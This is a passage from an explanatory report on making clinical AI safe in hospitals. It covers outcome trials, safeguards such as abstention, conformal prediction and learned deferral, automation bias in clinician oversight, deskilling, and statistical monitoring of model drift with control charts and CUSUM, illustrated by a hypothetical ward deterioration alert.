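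Even careful local validation cannot show whether using a model helps patients, which is what a trial measures. The 2013 ward alert would easily have passed local validation, since the patients it flagged were nearly nine times as likely to die as those it did not flag, but the alert did not help them. A trial can show that a certain kind of alert, with a certain staff response, benefits patients, but each hospital still has to check that the model predicts well on its own wards. For software that only reorders a queue, a silent trial may be enough. The case for a trial of patient outcomes is much stronger when a model decides who gets treatment, or when its alerts take nurses away from other patients.

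Hospitals can also run a trial while introducing a system. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a cardiac arrest model in several South Korean hospitals. In this design, every participating group eventually gets the system, but they start in random order, and those still waiting are the comparison group. A hospital that plans to introduce an alert on all its wards over a year could do the same by drawing lots for the order.

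## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how far?

Testing may show that a ward alert misses one deteriorating patient in five, but reducing that risk requires safeguards. The risk management standard ISO 14971 sets the order in which manufacturers should consider them. Manufacturers first try to remove the hazard through the design. If they can't, they add protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic cut-off. Warnings and training come last. EU medical device law sets the same order. Unlike a design change, a warning works only if the nurse on duty has read it, remembers it and has time to act on it.

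### Three kinds of safeguard on the ward

One way to design out a hazard is to narrow the intended use. On the hypothetical ward, 76 of the 500 deteriorating patients get no timely help if nurses relax when the alert is silent. In one small group, the alert catches only 20 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. Relaxed nurses overlook 18 of the 30 it misses, and about one more patient waits too long because nobody answers the alert promptly, so about 19 get no timely help. If the alert did not cover this group, and nurses checked its patients as carefully as they did before the alert existed, 20 would get no timely help. The alert does almost nothing for these patients but still produces false alarms, so the maker could exclude the group until it has better data.

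Exclusion can backfire if nurses don't know which patients are excluded and take silence as a good sign. They will then overlook 30 of the 50. The screen should therefore show "not covered" beside excluded patients' names.

The software could pass an unanswered alert to the response team after 15 minutes. If this brings a prompt response to half of the 40 alerts that would otherwise not get one, the number of patients without timely help falls from 76 to 68. This safeguard does not help the 100 patients whom the alert never flags.

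The hospital could also teach nurses during training that a silent alert does not mean the patient is stable. If every nurse then checked as carefully as before, the number would fall to 56. This would be a bigger reduction than the automatic hand-over provides, but it depends entirely on nurses changing their habits.

A fallback is a safeguard for when the system is down. Suppose ten patients deteriorate during an outage. With the alert working, one or two would have gone without timely help. If the scores freeze and nobody notices, nurses who have relaxed their checks will overlook six, compared with four if the screen goes blank and nurses return to their normal checks. The software should therefore clear old scores from the screen, and the hospital should have a plan for the outage, such as measuring vital signs every two hours and adding up a simple score on paper. Sebin and Sebin want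 hospitals to define such procedures in advance.

### Withholding an answer

Abstention is more selective than excluding a whole group, because the software withholds only the outputs that are too uncertain. Coverage is the share of patients who get an output. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the remaining outputs, but staff have to handle more patients without one.

Suppose the ward alert keeps its 5% threshold but shows "uncertain" for the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk between 2% and 5%. A nurse then takes a full set of measurements from each of them and recognises all 50 who are deteriorating. The last row of the table shows what happens if the software withholds 3,000 results.

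| Results withheld | Coverage | Deteriorating patients among those treated as low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 of 8,650 (1.2%) |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50 of 7,650 (0.7%) |
| 3,000 | 70% | 20 of 5,650 (0.4%) |

The first 1,000 checks find one deteriorating patient per 20 checks, and the next 2,000 find one per 67. Withholding 1,000 results would reduce the number of patients without timely help from 76 to 46, more than any of the measures above. But the extra checks would overload the response team if it had to make them, just as a lower threshold would. The benefit also depends on the software being uncertain about patients who are deteriorating. If it picked 1,000 low-risk patients at random, the nurse would find about 12 deteriorating patients instead of 50.

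*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which tested language models on invented clinical cases, distinguishes two alternatives to deciding: asking for more information and handing the case to a clinician. If a ward patient's breathing rate is missing, the system should ask for a measurement before handing the case to a doctor. The paper warns that unnecessary hand-overs can delay care or add to clinicians' work, as rejected images did in the Thai eye clinics. It also notes that no clinically validated standard exists for when to hand over a case.

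### Choosing the cut-off with conformal prediction

The 2% cut-off in this example was arbitrary. Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, derives a cut-off from past cases and guarantees an average error rate. In the split version, the developer trains the model on one part of the data and sets another part aside for calibration.

Suppose the hospital accepts that the software will wrongly clear (treat as low-risk) 10% of deteriorating patients. It takes 99 past patients who deteriorated and whose records the developer did not use in training. It scores each prediction as 1 minus the predicted risk, so a higher score means a worse prediction. A patient who deteriorated despite a predicted risk of 3% scores 0.97. The hospital uses the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. If that score is 0.98, the software may clear a new patient only if the predicted risk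 is below 2%.

The cut-off is the 90th smallest score because this gives the next deteriorating patient a 90% chance of scoring no higher than it. If this patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. In any of the first 90 places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the software does not clear the patient. In general, with *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up to a whole number. Here *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

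This reasoning holds even for a poor model, but the 90th patient might then have a predicted risk of only 0.1%, and the software would clear hardly anyone. The choice of calibration cases does matter. If the hospital calibrated on all admissions, software that cleared everybody would be wrong about only the 5% who deteriorate, well within the 10% limit.

The guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and patients. Another 99 patients would give a slightly different cut-off. The error rate averages 10% over many such samples, but for any single cut-off it could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The rate can also differ between groups of patients. The software could wrongly clear 20 of the 50 deteriorating patients in the small group and 30 of the other 450, and the overall rate would still be 10%. The hospital could calibrate separately for the small group, but at about five cases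 a month it would need 20 months to collect 99.

The guarantee does not hold after a distribution shift, when new patients' data differ systematically from the calibration cases. If night staff stop recording breathing rates, for example, the software could clear far more than 10% of deteriorating patients. The method does not warn the hospital when this happens.

### Recognising unfamiliar patients

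One way to check whether a new patient resembles the training data is to measure the distance to the nearest training cases. Another is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, since they tend to agree on familiar cases.

Either way, the developer has to decide how unusual a patient must be before the software flags them. Suppose 100 of the ward's 10,000 admissions are of a kind absent from the training data. A detector that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 575 flags, of which about one in seven is correct.

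The miss rate of such detectors depends on what has changed. A detector that examines only the inputs will miss a change in how they relate to the outcome. It can also react to the wrong difference. In the silent trial of the Toronto kidney model, a detector that compared the infants' ages would have flagged a harmless difference and missed the new file format that made the model useless. Hospitals should therefore test a detector on the shifts they are worried about, such as missing breathing rates, and not rely on a general claim that it recognises unusual inputs.

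### Learning when to defer

An image that makes a model uncertain may be just as hard for a clinician. In learning to defer, developers therefore train a system to estimate which of the two is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, CoDoC, developed mainly by researchers at Google and DeepMind.

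CoDoC's only input is the confidence score from an existing diagnostic model, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without altering that product. To train it, developers need past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. CoDoC uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinicians do better at each score, weighting missed disease against false alarms as the hospital chooses. If a new image's score falls in the range where clinicians do better, they read the image without AI. The model decides the other cases alone. Few training cases have the disease, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a handful of cancers from determining where the range begins and ends.

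The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England. The usual procedure, with two readers and sometimes a third opinion, had a sensitivity of 67.6% for cancers found within 39 months and a specificity of 96.1%. With CoDoC, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, although these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

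For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the specificity of three of five commercial products but did not help the two most accurate ones. The team then fitted the best possible rule based on those two products' confidence scores directly to the test cases, and still found almost no room for improvement. A hospital with suitable past cases could run the same check before paying for a deferral system.

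CoDoC's benefits were also uneven. For women over 70, the diagnostic model had much lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these cases, even though it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the reader.

All these results come from simulations that used stored images and readers' earlier opinions. A radiologist who received only the cases the model could not settle would see far fewer ordinary mammograms and might read the cases differently. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its theory does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. It also names unclear accountability as a risk when a model and a person share a decision.

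Later tests have been less favourable to learned deferral. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), a standard two-stage method did worse on chest X-rays read by radiologists than a new version that also lets the radiologist see AI guidance on deferred images. Such guidance could bring back automation bias, which CoDoC avoids on deferred cases by leaving clinicians to read them unaided. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) suspected that learned deferral would perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs because it depends on its training data. Using a large set of eye data, they compared it with simply measuring the model's uncertainty, which they concluded may be a promising alternative.

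### Do clinicians catch wrong advice?

Another safeguard is to leave every decision to a clinician who can overrule the software. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* lists pause and override controls among the ways to provide it. Oversight reduces the risk only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong.

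*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of how AI predictions affected diagnoses by 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, but systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

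About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have revealed the bias, but these clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was 2.3 points less than the fall without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may have had some protective effect, but even at the top of that range they would have prevented less than two-thirds of the loss in accuracy.

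Half of the AI predictions in the study were biased, probably far more than in practice, and no real patients were at stake. If the gains and losses were the same in practice, AI advice without explanations would do more harm than good once about one in five predictions was biased.

Explanations have added little in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that simple explanations did not make AI advice more influential among 86 intensive care doctors. The explanations' effect on the doctors' prescriptions was unrelated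 to how useful the doctors said the explanations were.

Wrong advice can mislead experienced specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study of ten breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This second result supports the assumption that ward nurses relax when no alert sounds. Both experiments contained many more errors than a screening programme would, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in routine care.

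People also over-rely on advice from other people. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Where oversight works

Clinicians catch some AI errors, sometimes most of them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose own answer was right stuck to it 85.6% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations never reached the final notes. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, radiologists supported by AI had the same specificity as the usual two readers and higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%).

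According to research that Sebin and Sebin cite, meaningful oversight requires clinicians to know enough to judge the output, have the time and attention to consider it, have the authority to overrule it, and be able to intervene in time to make a difference. A nurse at the bedside who sees a patient struggling to breathe meets the first condition because she has evidence that the model lacks, unlike a colleague who sees only the score on a central screen.

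Even a nurse who meets all four conditions can't catch a fault that shows only across many patients. Sánchez suggests that because clinicians saw the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts one patient at a time, hospitals used it for years without recognising how poorly it performed. Bedside oversight therefore can't replace monitoring the whole system.

### Designs that help people disagree

Letting clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's has not reliably worked as a safeguard. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, found no significant improvement in overall performance when people saw the AI's advice later or only on request. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

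The AI may also repeat the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it gave a second opinion, but in 3% when it gave the first. A clinician who takes such agreement as independent confirmation will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

Showing the AI's uncertainty can help, but it has side effects. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checking medication relied too heavily on an AI that did not show its uncertainty. Those who saw it were more likely to reject correctly filled medication, even when the AI advised accepting it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which information about certainty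 improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

Training may not be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging trial, in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three cases contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be small, and a green light would increase the risk if the other models made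 the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Software can also withhold some of its recommendations. Sebin and Sebin cite a study in which selective withholding reduced automation bias in a model of how people use such advice.

### Keeping the skill to work without AI

If an alert fails, patients depend on staff who can manage without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. Over the next three months, they used AI for some patients, and the rate in examinations without it fell to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

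In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 endoscopists in Norway, whom they followed through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, although the statistical uncertainty means a modest decline is possible. The less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for the patients and other factors.

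The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. The Norwegian researchers tested people after the AI was removed, leaving time for old habits to return. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while using it on others. An unexpected outage on the ward is closer to the Polish situation, because nurses have no time to readjust after losing the alert. Sebin and Sebin recommend studies of planned downtime, in which a hospital could switch off the alert with extra staff on hand and count how many deteriorating patients the nurses find without it.

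## How is a decline in performance detected?

Safeguards chosen for an alert that misses one deteriorating patient in five may be too weak if the alert starts to miss one in three. The software gives no sign of this decline, because it keeps producing scores and most still look plausible. A hospital has to compare current records with those from a time when the alert worked well to notice the change.

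### What a hospital can watch at once

Some records are available within minutes. On the hypothetical ward, these include the number of patients scored, the share of breathing rates that are missing, the average predicted risk, the number of alerts, and how often nurses answer or override them. Outcomes are known later. *Driving Healthcare Innovation* calls the early records leading indicators and the outcomes lagging indicators.

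A decline in the ward alert's performance is easy to detect because the hospital knows within 24 hours whether a patient went to intensive care or died. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, the hospital has to wait a month to learn the outcome. Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well such a model predicts five-day survival. This substitute outcome need not be as rigorous as one in a drug trial, because a false alarm does little harm.

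Simple counts reveal many technical faults. The radiology group at the Mayo Clinic in the United States described in *State of the AI* counts how many times each of its 17 algorithms runs every week. The count fell to zero for two of them. In one case, the text label that the routing software used to recognise suitable scans had changed. In the other, a change to the computer systems had disconnected the algorithm, and the group retired it because another model could do the job. Before the group tracked these counts, it often learned of such failures from radiologists who were still waiting for results.

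Alert rates are harder to interpret, because a rise in the ward's rate from 13.5 to 20 alerts per 100 admissions could mean either that more patients are ill or that the scores have become too high. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a hospital that shut down its sepsis alert service after alerts more than doubled during the coronavirus pandemic. A surge of that size can overload staff whatever its cause, so a hospital should respond before patient outcomes are known.

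Override rates are also ambiguous. If nurses dismiss fewer alerts, the alerts may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked staff at two British National Health Service trusts to accept or reject the findings of commercial chest X-ray software in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, and the team took the rise as a possible sign of automation bias. But the study did not assess whether the software was right, so staff there may instead have learned when to trust it.

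### A test for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single measurement. For every value, it computes the share of each sample at or below it. The test statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between the two shares. If both samples come from the same source, a large gap is unlikely.

Suppose the hospital takes one score from each of 1,000 admissions at the alert's launch and 1,000 this month, and records how old the breathing rate used for each score was. At launch, 80% of the rates were at most four hours old, and now 70% are. If no other age gives a wider gap, *D* is 0.10. With samples of *n* and *m* admissions, chance produces a gap larger than about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) only 5% of the time. Here that limit is 0.061, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the scores now use older measurements.

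The result depends heavily on the sample size. With 100 admissions in each sample, the limit is 0.19, and the hospital would miss the same change. With 100,000, the limit is 0.006, and a change of one percentage point would raise an alarm even though it would probably harm nobody.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a test for drift on X-rays. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed, was 0.41 without drift and below 0.001 when the images came from another manufacturer's equipment.

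An image contains too many numbers to test one by one, so software condenses each image to a short list of numbers and compares the lists from two periods, often with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, the software shuffles the images between the two periods many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the images have probably changed.

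### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

An input test can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the models' internal representation of the images in ways that the final layer ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. A monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

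The team then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor flagged 97% of the changes and the output monitor flagged 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability best indicated how much the errors in the predicted probabilities grew, but a measure of the internal representation best indicated losses in AUROC. A hospital that monitors only the outputs could therefore miss some harmful changes. These percentages may not hold in a hospital, because the alterations were artificial and both models fell short of the team's quality standard even on unaltered images.

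Real data can also drift with little change in a model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The model's AUROC barely changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the drift after a delay. Kore and colleagues recommend using such tests to trigger re-evaluation, especially where correct diagnoses are too expensive to collect continuously.

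The test's sensitivity varied in ways the team could not explain. In simulations, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients aged 65 and over had to increase by 30%. Sensitivity also depended on sample size. The test never detected an increase in the share of men with 500 images per sample, but with 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40%. A small radiology service may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

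Performance can also fall while the inputs look normal. Suppose the intensive care unit opens more beds and begins to accept milder cases from the ward. Patients with a predicted transfer risk of 1% now have an actual risk of about 2%, but a test of the inputs or the predictions will not detect the change.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

A hospital can use the predictions of a well-calibrated model to estimate how many patients will deteriorate. Among 10,000 admissions to the ward, the 1,350 patients with an alert have an average predicted risk of about 30%, so about 400 of them should deteriorate. The other 8,650 have an average risk of about 1.2%, so about 100 of them should deteriorate without an alert. The hospital can therefore estimate the model's sensitivity as 400 out of 500, or 80%, without looking at these patients' outcomes.

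Other methods use past patients whose outcomes are known. Importance weighting gives more weight to past patients who resemble the current ones. If the share of patients over 80 has doubled from 20% to 40%, each past patient over 80 counts twice and each younger one counts as three-quarters. The hospital then recalculates sensitivity from the weighted records. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a simpler method, difference of confidence. If a model's average confidence has dropped by five percentage points since validation, the method assumes that its accuracy has dropped by five points too.

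According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this kind commonly assume that only the mix of inputs has changed and that patients with the same inputs still have the same chance of the outcome. The new intensive care beds break this assumption. If most of the extra transfers are patients below the alert threshold, missed cases might rise from 100 to 200. The true sensitivity would then be 67%, but the estimate would still be 80%.

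Missing data can also break the assumption. If nurses skip the breathing rate only in patients who look well, a missing value is a sign of low risk, but it stops being one once night staff skip the measurement for everyone.

The estimates can be far off even in favourable tests. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ways to estimate sensitivity and precision (another name for positive predictive value). On one set of artificially altered photographs, using the model's confidence scores without correction gave an average error of about 40 percentage points. The best methods were off by about 8.5 points, almost the size of a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. A hospital can use such estimates to decide when to collect outcomes, but not as a substitute for those outcomes.

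### Control charts

Even if the ward alert's sensitivity stays at exactly 80%, the number of missed cases will vary from month to month. With 50 deteriorating patients a month, the alert might miss 7 in March and 13 in April. Quality teams call this common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline. Hospitals have long used control charts to tell the two apart, and Feng and colleagues propose using them for AI as well.

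A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, compares each point with the limits separately. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average. For the ward's missed cases, the average is 10 a month and the standard deviation about 2.8, so the hospital would investigate if the alert missed 19 or more in a month. The Shewhart chart works well for sudden, large faults but poorly for moderate ones. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the alert would miss 15 cases in a typical month, and the hospital would wait about seven months on average for a count of 19 or more.

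Feng and colleagues recommend separate charts for the outcomes, the inputs and the relation between them. On the ward, the first could show the share of patients who deteriorate, the second the share of missing breathing rates, and the third the difference between predicted and observed deteriorations. A chart of the AUROC alone would not show whether performance declined because the patients were different or because the relation between measurements and outcomes had changed. If deterioration is more common in winter, the hospital can chart the difference between the observed number of deteriorations and the number expected for that season.

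In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, the relation between a blood pressure model's inputs and the outcome changed at the 30th patient, and a control chart raised an alarm at the 35th. The simulated change was large and each patient's outcome was available immediately, so detection would be much slower in most hospitals. Patients also vary more than the manufactured products for which control charts were first developed.

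### A CUSUM chart for the ward

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so it can detect a moderate decline that no single month would reveal. In its one-sided form, the hospital updates a running total *S* each month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here, *x* is the month's deviation from the normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance *k* is subtracted every month so that ordinary variation does not accumulate. *S* never falls below zero, so a run of good months cannot hide a later decline. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds the limit *h*. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best *k* is half the shift that the user wants to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

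In this example, the ward uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4. For simplicity, exactly 50 patients deteriorate each month. After the first month, the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to about 74%, so the average number of missed cases rises from 10 to about 13 a month, or by roughly one standard deviation.

| Month | Missed cases | *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
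| 3 | 13 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.06 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 14 | 1.41 | 4.49 |

The alarm comes in month 9, the eighth month of reduced sensitivity. Eight months is also the average delay for a shift of this size with these settings. By then, the alert has missed 24 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. No single month comes near the Shewhart limit of 19.

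If performance doesn't change, a chart with these settings raises a false alarm about once in 340 periods. Raising *h* to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer but lengthens the average delay from about eight periods to ten. The chart detects larger declines sooner. With *h* = 4, it would take about four months on average to detect a fall in the ward's sensitivity to 70%.

Plotting the chart every week instead would not shorten the delay much, because each week would include only about 12 deteriorating patients. The delay depends mainly on how quickly cases accumulate.

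### How many cases it takes

The required number of cases is easier to calculate for a single test. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of true cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Since one admission in 20 involves deterioration, 109 cases require about 2,200 admissions. To detect a fall to 75% instead, the hospital would need about 418 cases, or 8,400 admissions.

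The ward, with 1,000 admissions a month, collects 109 cases in a little over two months. A hospital with 200 admissions a month needs 11 months. For a group that accounts for a tenth of the cases, the ward needs almost two years and the small hospital needs nine years. By then the staff, the patients and probably the software will have changed, so the test would average over different situations.

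A small hospital can pool its data with other hospitals that use the same model. Pooling reveals faults the hospitals share, such as a bad software update, but can hide a fault that affects only one of them. To find local faults, the small hospital has to rely more on early signals and on reading the records of patients the model missed. If three missed patients all had no recorded breathing rate, that proves little statistically, but it is enough reason to look at how night staff record breathing rates.

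Collecting outcomes is also expensive if experts have to supply them. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that evaluating one imaging model locally costs about 25 Canadian dollars per case, mostly for radiologists' time. At that price, checking 2,200 X-rays to find 109 collapsed lungs would cost about 56,000 dollars. The actual cost would probably be lower, because *FLARE* allows 22 minutes to label each case and a chest X-ray should take less.

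Monitoring more measures produces more false alarms. If the hospital tests 20 independent measures every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is 64%. A stricter limit of 0.25% per measure would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the hospital would then need about 228 cases instead of 109 to detect the same fall in sensitivity. It is better to monitor a few measures, with the response to each agreed in advance, and use the rest only during investigations.

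### What monitoring has found

The largest study of a model in use, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined the Care Assessment Needs score. The US Veterans Health Administration calculates this score for more than five million patients to rank them by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The study compared scores from 2016 to 2020 with outcomes in the following years. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose slightly, adding an estimated 18,288 false positives. Accuracy and the AUROC remained stable.

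The positive predictive value fell mostly because a smaller share of patients died or went to hospital. That share dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly during the pandemic, while the score's sensitivity stayed at about 48%. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, this drop alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. Some of the new false positives may have been ill but stayed away from hospital. A chart of the outcome rate would have revealed the change, unlike a chart of accuracy or the AUROC.

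Even so, the decline made a measure of care quality less reliable. Managers used the score to check how many high-risk veterans received palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. Among flagged patients who received it, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

Drift does not always matter to patients. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, a team mostly from a healthcare software company, simulated the use of models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, with data that extended into the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but neither the AUROCs nor the models' net benefit at the relevant thresholds changed significantly, and alerts did not surge.

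Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts that adjust for patients' age and sex. For each finding, such as fluid around the lungs, the charts accumulate evidence that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved. The team set the alarm limits so that about 5% of charts would raise a false alarm over the study period. Most findings stayed stable. There were a few alarms, but with so many charts, some could be due to chance. The results cover only one of the two trusts, because the platform deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them. The study used stored X-rays, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the platform.

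There is good evidence that models drift, but little evidence that any particular monitoring method detects the drift in time to protect patients. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources from all industries that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, and only nine had evaluated monitoring in live production.

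### Who responds to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found in interviews that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. One informaticist at a large academic centre recalled that the centre had done no monitoring about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

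*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic approach at Stanford Health Care. Stanford's monitoring plans cover whether an AI system runs, predicts well and still benefits patients and staff. For each measure, the plan states when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. On the platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), a model goes back to a silent trial if a measure crosses its limit. If the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

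Monitoring needs several kinds of expertise. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Feng and colleagues want hospitals to create units dedicated to AI quality. They expect hospitals and developers to share the work, since a developer can compare many hospitals but has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product.

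### Finding the cause

Feng and colleagues recommend organising an investigation with a cause-and-effect, or fishbone, diagram. The team writes the decline at the head and possible causes along the branches, grouped into changes in the outcome, in the inputs and in the relation between them. Inputs that the model relies on heavily deserve the most attention.

If the ward's CUSUM chart raises an alarm, the IT specialist first checks whether the software ran without interruption and whether anyone changed its version, the threshold or a data connection. The data scientist then compares the inputs with those from before the decline, separately for each ward and shift. If breathing rates are missing mostly at night, the nurses can explain why. If the inputs look normal, the team groups patients by predicted risk and compares how many in each group deteriorated before and after the decline. A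 rise among patients with the same predicted risk suggests that the relation between the inputs and deterioration has changed, and a clinician may know of a cause, such as the intensive care unit opening more beds. The team also has to consider whether nurses' responses to the model's alerts have changed the outcomes.

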